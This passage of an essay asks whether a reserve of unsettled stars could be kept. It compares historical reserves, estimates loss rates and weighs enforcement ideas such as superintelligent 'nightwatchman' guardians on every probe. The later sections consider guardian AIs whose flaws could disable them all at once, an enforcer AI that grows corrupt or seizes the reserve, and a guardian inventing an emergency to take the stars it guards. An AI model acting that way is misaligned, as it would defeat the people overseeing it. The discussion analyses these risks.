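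In April 2025, President Trump ordered faster permits for seabed mining under a 1980 US law. The United States has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created the Authority. Within days, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied under the US law to mine about 25,000 square kilometres between Hawaii and Mexico. The area corresponded to NORI-D, a block from the Authority's reserved areas that the Authority had allowed the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary to explore.

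The Metals Company later combined its requests to explore and to mine. In August 2026, the responsible US agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), published the combined application, which covers an area called TMC USA-A (The Metals Company, *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License*, 2026). Other companies have followed. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. passed an early check in its application to explore. By September, the government planned to start issuing permits within months (Edstrom, *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits*, 2026).

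The Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued NOAA on 30 September for certifying The Metals Company's exploration application without making the relevant documents public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The Deep Sea Mining Campaign used a public consultation to ask the US government to reject the company's application (Lowrey, *We told the US government to reject TMC's deep sea mining application*, 2026). On 9 November, the company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

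James (2026), in *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, argues that the US route lets companies bypass UN protections. If the company received a US permit, the Authority's members could refuse to recognise its rights or buy its metal, but they could not easily stop it from mining the seabed and selling the metal in the United States. The dispute counts against copying the Authority's rules for asteroids, which Ternier favours, unless the strongest spacefaring countries agree to them.

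A reserve in space would be vulnerable to the same manoeuvre. A company could survey part of the Virgo cluster with the holder's permission, then seek title to that part from a powerful country that had never joined the agreement.

### Governments that reduce their own parks

Governments that create nature reserves often shrink or weaken them later. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, by Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues (Science, 2019), counts legal decisions to loosen the rules in a protected area, make it smaller, or abolish it. The paper documents these decisions in the United States and the Amazonian countries and adds the data available for the rest of the world.

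Between 1892 and 2018, 73 countries made 3,749 such changes. They removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Spain, and loosened the rules in another 1.66 million. About 78% of the changes date from 2000 or later, and 62% were associated with industrial-scale extraction and development. There are more parks than there used to be and better records of what happens to them, so the recent increase doesn't prove that governments have become less reliable.

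Governments caused these losses through legal decisions, so guards at the border could not have prevented them. Later governments have reversed some. President Trump cut the Bears Ears National Monument in Utah by about 85% in 2017, and President Biden restored it in 2021. In April 2025, Trump opened part of a Pacific marine monument to commercial fishing. The effects of a law that briefly opened a reserve in space might be harder to undo, because someone could launch self-replicating probes before the next government repealed it.

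### The clergy reserves of Upper Canada

In 1791, the British Parliament required officials in Canada to set aside land for "a Protestant clergy" whenever they granted land to settlers. In Upper Canada, now southern Ontario, officials reserved about one seventh of the land, or nearly 10,000 square kilometres. The reserved lots were scattered among the farms.

The lots brought in little money, because few people would rent land when they could get their own cheaply. Settlers had to build roads past empty lots with no neighbours there to help, and their work raised the value of land they could not use. When the reformer Robert Gourlay asked townships in 1817 what was holding back their development, many blamed the reserves and other empty land.

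The Church of England claimed the income, although most settlers belonged to other churches. In 1827, Britain allowed the sale of up to a quarter of the reserves, and anger about the rest contributed to the rebellion of 1837. An 1840 law shared the income among several churches but did not end the dispute. In 1854, when the reserve was 63 years old, the Canadian legislature provided for clergy who already depended on the money and gave the rest to local governments.

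This history reveals a conflict between fairness and safety. A reserve with galaxies at every distance would be fairer to latecomers, but its nearest parts would lie beside growing settlements. The owners of those settlements would see the stars going unused, and would make them more valuable by building nearby. Neighbours might resent a reserve less if they shared its purpose, whereas the clergy reserves served a church that most of the settlers did not attend.

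### What separates the reserves that lasted

The Maasai, herders in what is now Kenya, kept reserves for a purpose their own people accepted. Leeson and Harris describe how councils of elders set aside some pastures for the dry season, while herders used others during the rains. British colonisers saw the resting pastures as wasted. They gave the most productive Maasai land to settlers and moved many of the Maasai to drier areas.

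| Reserve | Value | Cost of access | Visibility of a breach | Those excluded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy reserves | Rose as neighbours cleared land | Low | High | Most settlers | Sales from 1827, new use in 1854 |
| Maasai dry-season pastures | High | Low | High | A colonial power | Colonisers took the best land |
| Protected areas | Varies | Often low | Usually high | Industries and local users, some with political influence | 3,749 recorded legal changes by 2018 |
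| Reserved seabed | Potentially high | High, but falling | High | Companies, one with a powerful non-member's help | Mining permit undecided in November 2026 |
| Antarctic minerals | Uncertain | Very high | High | Companies with no mines there | No commercial mine |

A breach would have been easy to see in nearly every case, so visibility doesn't explain the different outcomes. Those who took or reduced the reserves mostly did so openly, through laws and government decisions. Seeing a breach helps only if somebody is willing and able to stop it.

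The cost of access and the strength of those excluded fit the outcomes better. But Antarctica has both the highest costs and the weakest opponents, so this comparison can't show which factor matters more, or how much the treaty contributed. The deadlock over protecting the Southern Ocean from fishing suggests that cost matters a great deal, since the fish are far cheaper to reach than the minerals under the ice.

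A reserve in space would resemble the clergy reserves in some ways and Antarctica in others. Once people had self-replicating probes, the owners of the solar system could easily reach the reserve, and they would also be the strongest of those excluded from it. A breach might stay invisible for millions of years. But distant galaxies would bring no income for just as long, so people who cared mainly about their own lifetimes would have little reason to take them, though they would have more reason to take nearby stars.

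These cases show how a reserve can fail, but not what would happen if AI systems enforced the rules for thousands of years. They also give little idea of how often reserves fail, because historians are more likely to remember a dramatic loss than a reserve that survived.

### Can history give an annual risk?

The clergy reserves suggest a risk of loss of 1.6% a year (one loss in 63 years), but nobody could confidently rule out any rate between 0.04% and 5.7% from a single case. At the lower rate, there would be a 2.5% chance of losing a reserve within 63 years, and at the higher rate, a 2.5% chance of keeping it that long (0.943^63).

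Sixty-five years without a commercial mine in Antarctica don't narrow the range of plausible annual risks much. Even if the risk were 4.5% a year, there would be a 5% chance of such a record (0.955^65 ≈ 5%). By the same standard, it would take about 3,000 years without a loss to conclude that the risk was below 0.1% a year (0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%).

The figures for protected areas cover many more cases. If the area that lost protection followed the same timing as the legal changes, governments removed protection from about 21,000 square kilometres a year from 2000 to 2018 (520,000 × 0.78 ÷ 19). The world had about 20 million square kilometres of protected land in 2018, or 47 million including protected seas, so the annual loss was roughly 0.05% to 0.1%. Including areas where governments only loosened the rules would make the rate about four times as high. This rate measures the area lost across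 many separate reserves, not the chance of losing one entire reserve, and the records are incomplete.

| Annual risk | Chance of surviving 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 1.6% | 62% | 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| 5.7% | 17% | 0.3% | Practically zero |

No single figure in the table is a responsible forecast for a reserve in space. The 0.1% used earlier is near the optimistic end of this range.

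The yearly risk of losing a reserve would probably change over time. It could be highest in the first decades, while some powers were growing much faster than others, and then fall if they reached a stable balance. Suppose a reserve had a 30% chance of being lost in its first 50 years and a risk of 0.001% a year after that. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 69% (0.7 × 0.99999^950). If the risk stayed at 30% for every 50 years, that chance would be 0.08% (0.7^20).

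## Protecting a reserve across interstellar distances

A reserve stays empty only if everyone who could launch a probe into it decides not to. Olson points out that a single decision to launch one fast, self-replicating craft is enough for expansion. Suppose 1,000 governments, companies and rich individuals could each launch such a probe, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them launches is about 1% a year, or 63% over a century (1 − 0.99^100). To reduce the annual risk to 0.1%, the reserve's holder would have to make each of them a tenth as likely to launch.

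### Chasing a runaway probe

Suppose a probe escapes from the solar system at 90% of the speed of light, and a year later the holder sends a craft after it at 99%. The probe is then 0.9 light-years ahead. The pursuer gains 0.09 light-years on it each year, so it catches up after ten years. By then, 11 years have passed since the escape and the two craft are 9.9 light-years from home.

If the probe travels at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the pursuer at a fraction *u*, and the pursuer leaves *d* years late, then

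distance at capture = d × u × v ÷ (u − v) light-years

For a pursuer that leaves one year late at 99% of the speed of light, this gives:

| Speed of the runaway probe | Time from escape to capture | Distance from home at capture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1.1 years | 0.11 light-years |
| 50% | 2 years | 1 light-year |
| 90% | 11 years | 9.9 light-years |
| 98% | 99 years | 97 light-years |
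| 99% | Never | Never |

Both figures grow in proportion to the delay. If the holder took ten years to notice the escape, the probe travelling at 90% of the speed of light would get 99 light-years away.

The probe could also stop before the pursuer caught it. About seven star systems are within 9.9 light-years of the Sun, and the probe would reach any of them first. It would arrive at the nearest, 4.2 light-years away, seven months before the pursuer. If the probe copied itself and the number of probes doubled every month, there would be more than a hundred by the time the pursuer arrived.

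The holder may not have a faster craft to send. Olson expects every ambitious civilisation to reach about the same practical speed limit, because launching becomes much harder near the speed of light. Early probes may be an exception. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, expects a mission launched in the next couple of decades to be slow enough for later ships to catch up with it.

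A radio warning can always outrun a probe. One sent on the day a probe left for the Virgo cluster at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about 500,000 years before the probe. But the warning would help only if somebody were already there to receive it.

### Why punishment comes too late

In its nightwatchman proposal, Forethought argues that the threat of punishment, which deters many people on Earth from taking what isn't theirs, can't work between galaxies. If someone took a galaxy in the Virgo cluster, the news would take 50 million years to reach Earth, and a force sent in response would take at least as long to get there. The intruders' probes could probably fill the galaxy with industry before anyone on Earth knew about them. Civilisations in neighbouring galaxies would find out sooner, but each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the resource-intensive work of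 punishment to others.

Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, as long as a ship once took to sail from England to Australia. In that time, light travels about a seventeenth of the distance to the nearest other star. All the planets are within a few light-hours of the Sun, so police and courts could still work in the solar system. Beyond it, people have to prevent violations, mostly by stopping spacecraft from launching.

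### Watching the launch sites

Fast launches take so much energy that they are hard to hide, at least for now. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to 90% of the speed of light takes 1.2 × 10^20 joules even with perfect efficiency. That is about a fifth of the energy humanity uses in a year, but someone who owned a billionth of the Sun's output could supply it in five minutes. A probe at 10% of the speed of light needs only 0.4% as much energy, so it would be easier to launch in secret but easy to catch up with. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the large power sources that fast probes need.

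The size of the first allocation determines how many places inspectors have to inspect. While everyone lives in the solar system, all the launch sites are around one star. Each settled star adds another place where people can build industry and launch probes. The table shows how reliably each star would have to prevent illegal launches to keep the total risk of one at 0.1% a year, if the stars' risks are independent.

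| First allocation | Stars to watch | Highest acceptable risk per star per year |
|---|---|---|
| The solar system | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The nearest 1,000 light-years | About 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% of the reachable universe | At least 10^20 | 1 in 10^23 |

This is a strong reason to keep the first allocation small, though people would have more reason to break the rules if their shares were too small to satisfy anyone. A reader of Forethought's proposal suggests dividing even the solar system in stages. People would get ten times their present resources, see what went wrong, and then get ten times more. The reader counts about nine such steps between today's resources and an equal share of the Sun's output. Measured by energy, there would be about 13, because humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts and the Sun gives off 4 × 10^26. Either way, people would learn a lot about how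 owners misbehave while inspectors could still reach them within hours or days.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would keep the peace on Earth and stop premature claims to space. Its example is a hypothetical treaty of 1700 in which England gave the other great powers all its parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody would honour that treaty today, because its signatories didn't speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving up. If a country made a similar deal now and launched probes to claim its share, the ASI would stop the probes.

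The post has no detailed plan for opening space to claims later. It proposes letting a consensus of the major powers change the system's duties or retire it, but does not name those powers because the United States and China may not matter in a century. It also suggests having one AI system decide what to do, a second check that the decision is within its authority, and a third carry it out.

A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* asks what happens when negotiations fail if nobody can go to war. On Earth, everyone could keep the property they have, but unclaimed space has no such default. A reserve would provide one by keeping space closed until the parties agreed. Powers that expected to win a race for space might reject that outcome, and the ASI's builders would need their consent while it was still too weak to overrule them.

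### A guardian on every probe

A single system in the solar system can't supervise people who have settled other stars. In August 2026, Forethought proposed that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guardian, which it calls a nightwatchman. The name comes from Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. The space supplement to *AI 2040* had already mentioned the idea in passing, and other writers had discussed similar ideas before that.

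The nightwatchman would be the strongest power in the new settlement and would have to remain so. It would therefore monitor industrial growth and the creation of any new superintelligence, which would have to either share its aims or be unable to interfere with it. The nightwatchman or a trusted delegate would probably also audit how people used computers and other resources. Every probe leaving the settlement would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman, so that any later settlement would have one too.

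The nightwatchman would enforce a code that forbids settlers to seize other people's property, create astronomical amounts of suffering, or do anything that could destroy the universe. One such danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether this can happen, but Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of a 25% chance that a civilisation with the most advanced possible technology could trigger it deliberately. The nightwatchman would also enforce any agreed limits on wasteful racing between probes, but settlers would otherwise govern themselves.

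Settlers could also ask a nightwatchman to enforce their contracts. If someone in Andromeda broke a promise to someone on Earth, the victim would not find out for 2.5 million years and might keep paying all that time. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could prevent the breach. Forethought also considers letting nightwatchmen collect taxes for public goods such as research or defence against aliens, but is less sure about this idea.

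Legitimate authorities could update the code. For example, voters might add a prohibition, or scientists might discover a new way to destroy the universe and send every nightwatchman a description of what to look for. The expansion of space would eventually stop updates from reaching distant settlements. Forethought doesn't expect many urgent updates, because people would probably finish most of the relevant science before leaving the solar system.

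A slow probe, or one that can't replicate, is harmless enough to travel without a guardian. Forethought admits that nobody knows exactly when a probe becomes dangerous. It advises against launching settlers before guardians, since the settlers might then outrun or overpower the guardians.

The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star system and the expansion of the universe had permanently separated the galaxies, because a disaster in one region could then no longer spread to the others. The Virgo cluster will stay within reach of the Milky Way for about 100 billion years, but Forethought thinks most lives might come after the separation, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. Switching off would also end the protection against astronomical suffering.

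### Forethought's own objections

Forethought worries that a bad code could become permanent, and that one flaw could disable every nightwatchman at once. Using several different designs could reduce the second danger, but each new design might have a flaw of its own. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If all the nightwatchmen share one design, there is a 1% chance that they all fail. With ten independent designs, there is almost no chance that all ten fail, but the chance that at least one fails is nearly 10% (1 − 0.99^10).

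Using one guardian design is safer against vacuum decay, since a single failure would be enough to destroy everyone, but using several may be safer for a reserve. If a tenth of the guardians failed, people might lose the parts of the reserve near those settlements. The failure would be contained only if the remaining guardians could stop the probes that escaped.

Forethought wants the system to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, over the whole future, is well below one. If at least 10^21 stars each had a guardian, each guardian's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in 10^21. Forethought accepts that nobody can achieve this today but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about software will eventually make it possible.

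The third objection is surveillance. The nightwatchman might have to watch every large industrial facility in a star system, which some people would consider incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought would match the level of surveillance to the danger, because a few people evading their taxes would do little harm, whereas a single case of vacuum decay would be irreversible. It wouldn't trust any present government with such powers, since tools built to find terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. Its support depends on strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, and without them it would probably oppose the proposal.

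### Guarding stars that nobody owns

The nightwatchman's property rule protects resources that belong to someone, so a guardian that followed it literally might let settlers take a reserve, which has no owner. The code would need a separate rule against sending probes to any star that the holder hasn't released, and would have to identify those stars with a list or a boundary that every guardian could recognise.

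With that rule, nightwatchmen could protect a reserve without entering it. If the first allocation were the nearest 1,000 light-years, about 10 million nightwatchmen could watch the places from which settlers might launch, whereas putting one at every star in the reserve would take at least 10^21. But they can't stop alien probes, or human probes that left before the system was in place, and nothing beyond the border would stop a probe that got past them.

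Anyone who can update the code could also open the reserve. If a simple vote can add a prohibition, a similar vote might remove the ban on entering, and whoever controlled the messages could release every tranche at once. The founders could design guardians to accept new restrictions quickly but to require approval from several independent bodies before a release. Legitimate releases would then be slower and easier to obstruct.

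The guardians' switch-off date also needs to change, because cosmic expansion will never put reserved stars in the settlers' own galaxy out of reach. If the guardians switched off once other galaxies were out of reach, a reserve inside the Milky Way would lose its protection while people could still take it. A guardian should therefore keep operating until the holder has released every star that its settlers could reach.

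### An enforcer with more than anyone else

Stone wants people to ban interstellar travel until they have a system that can prevent galaxy-wide disasters. It would have to:

- spread ahead of settlers or along with them;
- be impossible to overthrow or evade;
- know every route to disaster;
- see anyone who takes one of those routes;
- have the power to stop them;
- bring new alien civilisations into the arrangement, or cooperate with them.

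He remarks that the middle requirements more or less describe God.

*What to do in a vulnerable universe* describes a cap on ownership that would limit everyone's power, as an alternative to supervising everything they do. Only an enforcer could own more. If causing a disaster such as vacuum decay took the energy of 100 stars, the cap would have to be lower than that. The cap wouldn't help against dangers that need little energy, such as a single self-replicating probe. Owners could also pool their resources, so the enforcer might have to watch their communications and police their borders.

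The more easily owners can defend themselves, the more resources the enforcer would need. Suppose each owner has one star and can hold off a force with the resources of 99 stars. An enforcer with 100 stars beside every owner could respond quickly, but it would own 99% of everything (100 ÷ 101). If it kept one base of 100 stars for every 1,000 owners, it would own only 9%. At the density of stars near the Sun, those 1,100 stars would fill a sphere with a radius of about 40 light-years. News from the edge would take 40 years to reach a base at the centre, and help would take at least 40 more. Ten owners who combined their forces could also resist the base.

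An enforcer strong enough to protect the reserve is also strong enough to take it. The reserve would be an obvious source of any extra stars the enforcer needed, and an enforcer that used them would be hard to distinguish from an owner. Stone suggests a council could program and oversee the enforcer, but accepts that it might still become corrupt or change its values. Without an enforcer, owners could agree to unite against anyone who broke the cap. Stone expects this to fail often among billions of societies, because a few could decide to ignore the cap.

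He also quotes Jacob Watts's suggestion of a monitoring system with little power of its own. It would look only for dangerous projects, immediately delete all other information, and alert others, who would decide whether to act. Seizing it would be less tempting than seizing an all-powerful enforcer. The system is well suited to the solar system, where others could respond in time, but an alert about a fast probe that had already left would often come too late.

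The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to such control on principle. His paper *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies to Phil Torres, who argued that societies in space would diverge, fight one another and cause immense suffering unless some authority restrained them. Ćirković answers that attempts to impose uniformity caused history's worst atrocities, and that fear of diversity would equally justify repression on Earth. A rule against entering reserved star systems would be much narrower, because people could still live as they liked elsewhere. His objection applies more strongly to the surveillance and dominant enforcer that the rule might require.

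### Does attack or defence have the advantage?

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two advanced civilisations, each occupying a whole galaxy. An attacker in Andromeda could, in principle, combine the light of its stars into a laser of 10^35 watts. In a thousandth of a second, the laser would deliver the 10^32 joules needed to blow up the Earth, without warning. But the attacker would be aiming at positions five million years out of date, because light takes 2.5 million years each way. It could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but would almost certainly miss anything that had been moving at random.

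Projectiles can steer towards their targets, but they travel more slowly than light. One launched from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light would give defenders who saw the launch about 280,000 years' warning. The defenders would only have to push it off course. If it couldn't correct its path, a sideways push of one metre per second a century before impact would make it miss by about 3 million kilometres. This takes far less energy than the launch did. Invasion ships are an even worse option for an attacker, because they have to slow down, and their exhaust would reveal them for thousands of years.

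Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage, which grows with distance. Ćirković agrees, and adds that desperate defenders could destroy whatever the attackers had come to steal. Stone at first expected attackers to win because destruction is usually easier than defence. Nuclear weapons, for example, could take less than an hour to ruin a country that took centuries to build. In his later essay, he expects physics to favour defenders. Vacuum decay, if possible, would be an exception because no defence could stop it.

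The first intruder in an empty region would be the first to benefit from these advantages. Wiblin expects whoever takes a galaxy first to keep it. Ćirković thinks raiders would avoid defended systems because there are so many undefended ones. Even if people had settled and fortified 99% of a galaxy with 100 billion stars, a billion would remain undefended. An unguarded reserve would therefore be an easy target.

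| | Reserve with no guards inside | Reserve with guards inside |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | The first intruder can probably keep what it takes | Guards can hold off much stronger intruders, but people at home can't easily remove guards that go wrong |
| Attack has the advantage | The holder could drive intruders out, but so could a rival | A strong attacker can destroy the guards, so protection depends mostly on preventing launches |

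Guardians inside the reserve would need to act quickly. Suppose a guardian is allowed to use only one asteroid, 10 kilometres across with a mass of about 10^15 kilograms, and an intruder arrives with one tonne of equipment and doubles it every month. After 40 months, the intruder would have more material than the guardian (2^40 ≈ 10^12). A guardian five light-years away would not see the intruder for five years. The holder would therefore need a guardian at nearly every star, or a rule that let guardians build up their own forces in an emergency.

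Such a rule would be risky, because a guardian could invent an emergency to justify taking the stars it was supposed to protect. The best defence Wiblin describes would also use up the reserve, because a cautious civilisation would take its stars apart and spread the hydrogen among billions of habitats on unpredictable paths. To hand over intact stars, a holder would have to leave them where an enemy could aim at them and rely on moving guardians that the enemy couldn't find.
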